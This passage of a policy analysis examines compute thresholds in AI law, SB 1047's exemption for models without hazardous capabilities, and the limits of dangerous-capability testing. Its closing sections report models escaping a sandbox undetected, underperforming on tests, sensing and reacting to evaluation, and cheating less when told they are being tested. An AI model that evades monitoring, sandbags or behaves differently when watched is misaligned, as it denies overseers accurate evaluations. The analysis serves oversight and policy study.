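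If that pattern holds, a threshold could work well for years and then become badly outdated within months of a new design. Small experiments wouldn't give much warning, and frontier experiments cost too much for most researchers to run. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude. The evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, but it isn't precise enough to give legislators a formula for adjusting the threshold.

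Distillation can lower the compute further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it as a way to stay below a threshold but does not measure how much compute it saves. OpenAI's small reasoning models, which may or may not have been distilled, show how capable small models can be. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

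A rough check on o1-mini supports this. A Microsoft paper put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, several times what developers have reported using.

Reasoning models add a further complication, because a modest amount of training after pre-training can change what a model can do while hardly affecting its position relative to a threshold. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and they usually do better the longer they are allowed to work. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20 percent of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after pre-training, so R1's total was only about a quarter larger than its pre-training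 alone.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of extra training and extra thinking time, but it suggests that the old relationship between pre-training and ability, on which the thresholds were based, now explains much less of the progress. Caputo (2025) had warned that rules built on that relationship would work less well if developers stopped relying on ever larger pre-training runs.

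Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds have a loophole because they ignore the compute a model uses when it answers. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured. He still considers training compute useful for a first screening, but insufficient alone.

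Erben and colleagues reply that the people who use a model control these techniques, so a rule for developers needn't count them. This is only partly convincing, because the leading developers run their own models, decide how much compute each answer may use, and can deploy a model internally before any customer sees it.

### Open-weight and specialised models

A dangerous model below the threshold is most worrying if its weights are public, because nobody can withdraw it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The score doesn't show how much compute Z.ai used to train the model, so we can't tell from it whether GLM-5.3 is above the 10^26 threshold.

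The answer is clearer for some earlier open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B falls between the European and American thresholds. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on a cluster of 2,048 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second for three months, the run took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the American threshold. The true figure could be twice that and still be well below the threshold. Yet Ball and Ramakrishnan count DeepSeek among the companies that reproduced OpenAI's reasoning approach soon after o1.

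Biology models are smaller still, and Epoch AI's search found none trained with more than 10^25 operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, because of its other properties, including the specific kinds of input and output it handles. This is a legal argument about what the Act permits, not evidence that ESM3 has enabled any harm. American legislators would have to do more than lower the compute threshold to cover such a model. Their definitions also require a foundation model to be general, and a company could argue that a protein model isn't.

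### Which error is growing?

Any threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that these errors are unavoidable because most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups.

Whether each error is growing depends on the law's purpose. One aim is to watch the frontier, where new and poorly understood abilities appear first. For that purpose, a fixed threshold covers more models unnecessarily every year. If frontier compute grows fivefold annually, frontier models will use ten times as much compute as today's in about 17 months. This problem has already reached the European threshold, which Erben and colleagues think covers previous generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk.

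The other aim is to cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability, such as giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. That ability remains dangerous after newer models surpass it, although better defences may reduce the risk. The threshold therefore misses more of these models over time, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach the ability. Models above the threshold also become more capable, so the share of them that is harmless should, if anything, fall.

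The statutes define the harms by deaths and damage, which fits the second aim better. So for the American laws, missing dangerous models is the error that is more clearly growing. There is good evidence that models trained with less than 10^26 operations are becoming more capable, but much less evidence about how many of them could help cause a catastrophe, because benchmark scores in mathematics and coding don't measure that.

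The practical effect also depends on who makes the models. OpenAI's small models may fall below 10^26, but OpenAI still has duties if any of its other models is above it. The law misses a company entirely only when all its models are below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch such companies would also bring in many old and harmless models, so Erben and colleagues would do it only as a last resort and rely on individual designation first. To follow this advice, an American legislature would have to create the power to designate.

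### What could a law use instead?

Testing for dangerous abilities is the most direct alternative. The Commission's research service has published several studies of how this might work, and Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities.

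Tests for dangerous abilities come too late to decide who has duties during training. Results can also change with the wording of a question, and a developer can make a model underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a company gains nothing by not knowing how much compute it used.

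The number of users is easier to establish. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model, through an app or through other companies' software. The proposal is meant for risks such as bias, which become serious when many people depend on the same model, even one behind the frontier. User numbers suit that purpose well, but they are a poor criterion for frontier safety bills because one capable user could be enough for a biological attack, and a model that its developer uses only internally has almost no users. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model either, once people have downloaded it and run it privately.

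Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly regulate the company instead of asking which model is dangerous. In their sample wording, a developer has duties if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a safe financial product can become risky at any time if the bank fails. Similarly, a developer's security and monitoring affect the risk from its models long after training.

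Rules that apply to companies can also cover dangers that can't be detected from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a foreign government stealing a training method to build its own model. These rules also avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in whichever models it was training or running.

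One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. The usual answer is to include rules on affiliates, as the state laws do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

They also expect a spending threshold to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The same companies may well stay in the lead, but their budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include more than research, so they can't be compared directly with the proposed threshold. Still, spending that quadruples each year grows almost as fast as frontier training compute, and a fixed $1 billion threshold would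 soon cover companies well behind the frontier.

The more serious objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. They say that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that restricting who may possess or use capable models would work without close international cooperation.

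They also describe a compromise, in which a company that trains one model above 10^26 operations has duties covering all its risky activities. A spending test could be an additional requirement or an alternative way for a company to be covered. Current American measures come close to this, though many of their duties still concern particular frontier models. The compromise would cover a large company's small models and internal security, but not a new laboratory that matched the 2024 frontier with $15 million of computing.

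## How did the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities work?

Until June 2024, SB 1047 would have exempted a developer from most of its duties if the developer could show that its covered model had no hazardous capability. An Assembly committee then deleted this exemption, so it was not in the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### What counted as a hazardous capability

The California Legislature's 5 June version defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's ability to enable any of these harms:

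- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, if a human doing the same with the necessary mental state would be committing a crime, and if the conduct injured someone or stole or harmed property
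- other grave threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill defined a hazardous capability by what a model could do, whether or not anyone had been harmed. The definition included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. For example, a model that refused every question about pathogens still had a hazardous capability if it gave expert help once a specialist had removed the refusals. The bill counted these abilities because anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can make the same changes.

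The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter of 26 March for a coalition of trade associations, complained that this rule covered cases where "third parties essentially jailbreak the model" (get round its safeguards) (CalChamber, 2024). The clause did cover such cases, as its drafters intended. A more serious problem is that the definition set no limit on how much work the experts could do. With enough extra training on the right data, almost any large model might acquire a dangerous ability. A court might have borrowed the 25 percent limit on fine-tuning from the June version's definition of a derivative model, but the definition of hazardous capability did not refer to that limit.

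A harm also counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. Before June, the comparison was with someone who had no covered model. That would have been a strange standard once covered models became common office tools, because a model that merely made its users more productive might also have made a crime easier. The June version changed the comparison to someone who could use any smaller model or exempt covered model, but no non-exempt ones. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill and had wanted a change like this, called the result "very good" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

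Under the new wording, each exempt model became part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose every new model cuts the time an attacker needs by a tenth, and everyone agrees that a tenth is not significant. Each model then qualifies for the exemption, but after seven of them the time has fallen by more than half. The bill required a safety margin, but developers would have measured it from the same moving baseline.

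The Assembly's privacy committee found a different fault in the clause, which was that it could exclude too much. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, published by the California Legislature, gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered the robot, because its creator could just as easily have stabbed people without it. The bill's author and sponsors had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, and the committee narrowed the clause to cover only such information.

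### One developer's route to the exemption

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $278 million, so the model is covered. The company is not at the frontier, and a rival already sells a stronger model that has an exemption.

Under the 5 June text, the company could claim an exemption before it started training. It first had to take account of relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the proposed Frontier Model Division, along with the industry's best practices. Then it had to compare its planned model with an existing one. The planned model had to score lower on all relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general capability, than one of the following:

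- a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities"
- another model that already had an exemption

The first option would have suited a developer whose training run was very large but inefficient, or whose model was good at only a few things. Our company would use the second option and compare its model with its rival's.

Scoring lower on *all* the benchmarks is a strict condition. If the company's model had a 90 percent chance of scoring below its rival on each of 20 benchmarks, and the results were independent, its chance of doing so on all 20 would be about 12 percent. Real benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so the chance would be higher, but one unusual result could still defeat the claim.

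It was also unclear which benchmarks were relevant. The exemption clause referred to those "relevant under subdivision (f)", the definition of a covered model, but the same June amendments had removed the performance test from subdivision (f), and with it the subdivision's only mention of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Division was due to publish guidance on benchmarks for the exemption by July 2026, which would probably have solved the problem.

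The comparison was a way to meet a more general standard. The company had to be able to give "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, with a reasonable safety margin. The company also had to allow for changes after the initial training, such as further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. The bill gave no figure for the safety margin. If the company's forecasts of benchmark scores were typically off by five points, an expected score one point below the rival's would be weak evidence, while a gap of 15 points would be much stronger.

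Even a large performance gap might not have shown that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The deleted performance test had used benchmarks of *general* performance, and a model that scores lower than its rival on average can still be better at one dangerous task. For instance, if the company had trained its model on an unusually large collection of virology papers, lower scores in law and mathematics would not rule out dangerous capabilities in virology.

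If the company concluded that its model qualified for the exemption, it sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, stating the basis for that conclusion. No official had to approve the claim before training began. The company could then train and sell the model without writing a safety and security protocol, building a shutdown capability, or filing the annual compliance certificates required of other developers.

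The developer of an exempt model still had to report some safety incidents within 72 hours, including any in which the model acted on its own in a way that materially increased the risk of a hazardous capability being used. Theft of the weights was a reportable incident only for models without an exemption. If the developer sold access, it also had to publish its prices. The committee's analysis therefore slightly overstates the exemption in describing an exempt model as "not subject to any" of the bill's later requirements.

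### What happened if the developer was wrong

Suppose the company finishes training on 1 March and finds that its model writes code better than the rival's. The bill treated a good-faith error as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training, here by 31 March, and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. If the company caught an honest mistake early, it would face some weeks of delay and have to do the work it had hoped to avoid.

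The text was less clear about an honest mistake discovered in May, when the 30-day rule no longer protected the company. A separate clause removed the protection of an "unreasonable" exemption, defined as one where the developer reached the wrong answer because it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. Neither rule covered an error that nobody could have foreseen. A court would probably have let the exemption stand for the period before the discovery, since only unreasonable exemptions lost their effect, but the bill did not specify the company's position afterwards.

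A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of the model's release, NIST, the division, certain testing organisations or any developer of a comparable model had identified it. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading it held a developer responsible for a weakness that a competitor had found and kept to itself.

The bill also did not explain what happened to exemptions that depended on other exemptions. If a court had found the rival's exemption unreasonable, our company's claim would have lost its basis, and so would the claims of any firms that had compared their models with our company's. This could have happened years after the firms had released their models, and a later order to stop operating would have had little effect on open-weight models.

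### From "positive safety determination" to "limited duty exemption"

The exemption went through several versions in about three months.

| Version of SB 1047 | Name | Was the developer obliged to consider it? | What the developer had to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Positive safety determination | Yes | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| 16 April 2024 | Limited duty exemption | No | Same |
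| 5 June 2024 | Limited duty exemption | No | "Provide reasonable assurance" that there was none |
| Committee version, 18 June 2024 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) said that a developer "shall determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". Eight days later, the Legislature changed "shall" to "may" and replaced the procedure's name, which had suggested a safety licence that everyone needed, with one that described an optional release from certain duties. The amendment also dropped practices recognised mainly by academics and nonprofits from the guidance that developers had to follow.

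In a coalition letter of 8 May, published by the trade association SIIA (2024), opponents called the change "a distinction without a difference" because the test and the consequences of failing it were the same. They were largely right. A developer that did not want the exemption no longer had to examine whether it qualified, but it had the same duties as before.

The effect of the June change of standard is harder to assess. Taken literally, the old wording required a developer to exclude the *possibility* that its model *might* come close to a hazardous capability, which a company that was 97 percent sure could hardly claim to have done. Under the new wording, that company might well be able to give reasonable assurance, particularly as the bill added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". But the old standard already contained the word "reasonably", and thezvi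 thought the amendment mostly confirmed how lawyers would have read the old wording anyway. Both standards depended on what tests can show about abilities a model does not display.

### Was there a catch-22?

CalChamber made the best-known argument against the procedure in its March letter. It argued that developers need to train a model to test it, but the bill did not let them train the model until they had found it safe. According to CalChamber, this put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

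The second step of this argument was wrong even in March, when the procedure was mandatory. The developer had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, the bill listed what it had to do "before initiating training", which would have been pointless if training were forbidden. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described this alternative plainly. The coalition also described it in its May letter, noting that a developer without the exemption had to meet the same requirements as one that could not make the earlier determination. The catch-22 passage was missing from that letter but was back by June, when the Assembly committee quoted an updated version.

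The main steps for a developer without an exemption were as follows in the 5 June text:

1. Before training, it protected the model against theft and misuse, made sure it could shut the model down, and adopted a written safety and security protocol.
2. The protocol named the tests it would run and the results that would be good enough for an exemption, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.
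3. After training, it ran the tests.
4. If the results were good enough, it certified this under penalty of perjury, with its methods and results, and most of its duties ended.
5. If they were not, it kept its protections in place and added reasonable safeguards before any wide release.

This route was better designed than the one before training. The developer had an actual model to test, and it had to set the passing standard before seeing any results, so it could not easily lower the standard afterwards. The certificate was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after commercial or public release began, so a developer could release a model up to 30 days before certifying it.

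The bill forbade training in one case, when an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. A developer without the exemption could still satisfy this rule with good security and a careful protocol, even if it did not know whether the finished model would be dangerous.

A narrower version of the Chamber's complaint is correct. The company with the world's most capable model had no stronger model to compare it with, so in practice it could not claim the exemption before training. It had to meet the full duties during training and hope to be released from them afterwards. Companies behind it could then rely on its result. This put the heaviest burden on whoever was developing the most capable models, though it fell far short of banning them from training. That burden is reasonable if the purpose is to catch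 dangerous abilities when they first appear.

### Why the committee removed it

The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 with the exemption included. The privacy committee's analysis gave two reasons for removing the exemption. First, the analysis called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the Chamber's catch-22 passage to explain the difficulty. Second, it argued that the bill was based on the idea that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so "it makes little sense to fully exempt a subset".

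Neither reason is strong. The first applies only to exemptions claimed before training, so the committee could have removed those and kept the exemption for models that had been tested. The second conflicts with a statement a page earlier in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". For such models, the committee let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold starting in 2027. That would have exempted harmless models only as a group and only after a regulation, whereas the original exemption could cover them one at a time.

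A better argument against the exemption was that it let a company free itself from oversight on its own judgment, without prior approval, and a company behind schedule has an incentive to conclude that its model is harmless. The committee hinted at this when it described the exemption as a way for developers "to self-certify". Under the rules that replaced the exemption, every developer of a covered model had to have a protocol and assess the model's ability to cause critical harm, and from 2028 needed a certificate from an outside auditor. These requirements might have corrected a developer's false belief that its model was harmless.

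Some supporters of the bill regretted this change. They argued that removing the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer, because only harmless models would have been exempt. They expected many of the first models above the threshold to have no hazardous capability, so the exemption would have applied often. Without it, a company well behind the frontier would have to go through the full procedure for a model weaker than others already shown to be harmless.

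The reply is right about models that developers had judged correctly. For models they had misjudged, removing the exemption did add something. How much depends on how often developers would have claimed the exemption wrongly, which nobody knows because it never operated. Removal also added less of a burden than it might seem. A developer with good evidence that its model was harmless could still have used that evidence in its assessment, and a harmless model needs few safeguards to meet a "reasonable" standard. The evidence would have done less to reduce the burden of paperwork, annual reviews and audits.

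The exemption would have become less useful over time. Once tests found a hazardous capability in a leading model, companies catching up could no longer have used that model for comparison. They would have needed to find a weaker exempt model that was still stronger than their own, or test their own model after training. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, a leading developer would have found it harder to give reasonable assurance about cyberattacks.

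Removing the exemption also left the bill with a worse way to determine which models it covered. In early June, thezvi had praised the exemption for protecting harmless models that the bill would otherwise cover by mistake. thezvi considered the new $100 million cost test less necessary because a company behind the frontier could already claim an exemption. Two weeks later, only the cost test remained, and it did not depend on what a model could do.

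The committee did not satisfy the bill's opponents. In an August 2024 letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), a coalition still opposed the bill and argued that its effects went far beyond the largest companies.

### Other ways out

In the European Union, the Commission decides whether a model is exempt. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, it must reject them and the model keeps its classification, according to the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

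Unlike SB 1047, the European procedure doesn't rely on the developer's own judgment, but it has the same timing problem. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that a provider may have to notify early because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing in advance. A provider that notifies at that stage can base its arguments only on forecasts. The Chamber's objection would apply here as much as it did in California, and so would the answer that the provider can train the model and comply with the stricter rules. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that the Commission should rarely accept such arguments, which is awkward given how many older models the European threshold covers.

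The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to SB 1047's comparison between models. Companies that sign this voluntary code must normally use independent outside evaluators. A signatory can skip this step if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories whose models are similarly safe or safer also don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

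The Code requires more evidence of similarity than SB 1047 did. Similarity depends on architecture and other characteristics as well as benchmark scores, and a company usually has that information only about its own models and open-weight ones. Our imagined company could not easily have relied on its rival's closed model. But it could compare a modest update with its own previous release, and repeating an expensive evaluation is least likely to reveal anything new in that case. An error would also matter less than under SB 1047, because the Code's exemption is narrower and the company would still have its other duties.

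The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, took another approach in the model federal bill it published in April 2024. The bill would have set up a licensing system for advanced AI, with a fast-track exemption for tools such as self-driving cars and fraud detection. The exemption depended mainly on the kind of system a developer was building, so the developer would not have had to prove that a general-purpose model lacked a dangerous ability. This would have made the exemption much easier to apply, but a harmless large chatbot would not have qualified.

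SB 53 has no equivalent of the limited duty exemption, so a model above its compute threshold stays covered however weak it proves to be. This matters less than it would have in SB 1047, because SB 53's duties are lighter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Each large developer also sets thresholds in its own safety framework for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model falls well below them, the developer may have little to do beyond assessing it and publishing the required report.

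The definitions in the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act as introduced don't exempt models that tests show to be harmless either. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could exempt harmless models by raising the thresholds, but that would also exempt every other model below the new thresholds, including any dangerous ones.

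## Can tests show that a hazardous capability is absent?

Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability far more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has the skill to do so, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have been held back by a badly worded request, a missing tool, a refusal or too few attempts. SB 1047's exemption required developers to show that a hazardous capability was absent, so it depended on how well testing can rule out these other explanations.

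### How developers test for dangerous abilities

The decisive experiment in biology would test whether a novice using the model can build a working weapon. Nobody can run it, so developers test parts of the task instead. Anthropic describes a typical set of tests in its 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos is the less restricted version of a model that Anthropic offers for general use as Fable.

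Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

In the automated tests, the model plans how to acquire a pathogen, answers virology questions that include images, and designs DNA fragments to get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Other tests involve people. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. In expert red teaming, specialists develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts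 could provide).

Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The scores vary so widely that they probably depend a good deal on who is asking. Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward.

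For cyberattacks, evaluators can let the model attempt something close to the real task on a simulated network called a cyber range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had two such ranges in the spring of 2026. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts. It solved the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

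Tests for autonomy mostly use long software and research tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In the tests, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

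### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, one sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

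The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95 percent upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower or zero.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Whether a bound of 1 percent is good enough depends on how easily an attacker can try again. At a 1 percent success rate, someone who can run a cyberattack automatically and see whether it worked has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A biological weapon would take much longer to attempt, so a low success rate offers more protection against one.

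Automated tests can easily reach 300 attempts, but trials with people can't. One of Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.1 gave five teams, each built around a PhD biologist, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. If five teams attempted a pass-or-fail task and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 45 percent. At 16 hours each, 300 trials would take 4,800 hours of team time.

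The bound also applies only to the method tried. Three hundred attempts with one prompt and no web search reveal little about what the model can do with a better prompt and specialist software. If the prompt contains a misleading instruction, the evaluator has in effect observed the same failure 300 times. Nor does the bound apply to the model after fine-tuning, which SB 1047's definition of a hazardous capability allowed for.

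A negative result can go out of date quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved AISI's second cyber range a month after the model's launch. The newer version may have been more capable, or the launch version might also have solved it with better prompting. Either explanation would have been a problem for a developer claiming SB 1047's exemption, who had to allow for further training as well as better prompting.

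### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), added protection against misuse for weapons and against theft of the weights by sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required them if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

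Opus 4 fell into that uncertain range. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company ran uplift trials, expert red teaming, long virology tasks and several automated tests, but still could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's rule, like SB 1047's exemption, put the burden of proof on the developer.

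By 2026 the tests were less useful for such decisions. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic changed its policy in February to put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many tests, so Anthropic had to rely partly on judgement when it concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

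Anthropic has since treated its leading models as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it called the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. It decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. It still restricted access to the riskier biology abilities. In a published outside review of the Mythos 5.1 CB-2 decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on tests that take a lot of human work.

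The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports another exercise, in which participants had 16 hours for a task involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". This is a good point. Under SB 1047, a developer that sought the exemption after training would have had to name the passing results before running the tests.

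People can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a numerical threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either, and Mowshowitz disagreed. METR had tested an early version in September and was "uncertain", though it thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

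Treating an uncertain result as dangerous has drawbacks too, because safeguards also block legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

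### When a model holds back

A model that refuses to answer may score low on a task it could have done. For the tests most affected by refusals, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, but even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Refusals can greatly reduce how often a model shows a capability in tests. AISI recently tested whether models could escape from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and published the results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of runs. In the most weakly protected sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. If the refusal rate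 was the same in that sandbox, it escaped in only about 16 percent of all runs. The 16 percent figure describes the model's current behavior, but the 45 percent figure is the better guide to what someone could do with it after removing the refusals.

Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test or changed its behaviour. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

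Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. It used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

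*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. The task gave each model an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

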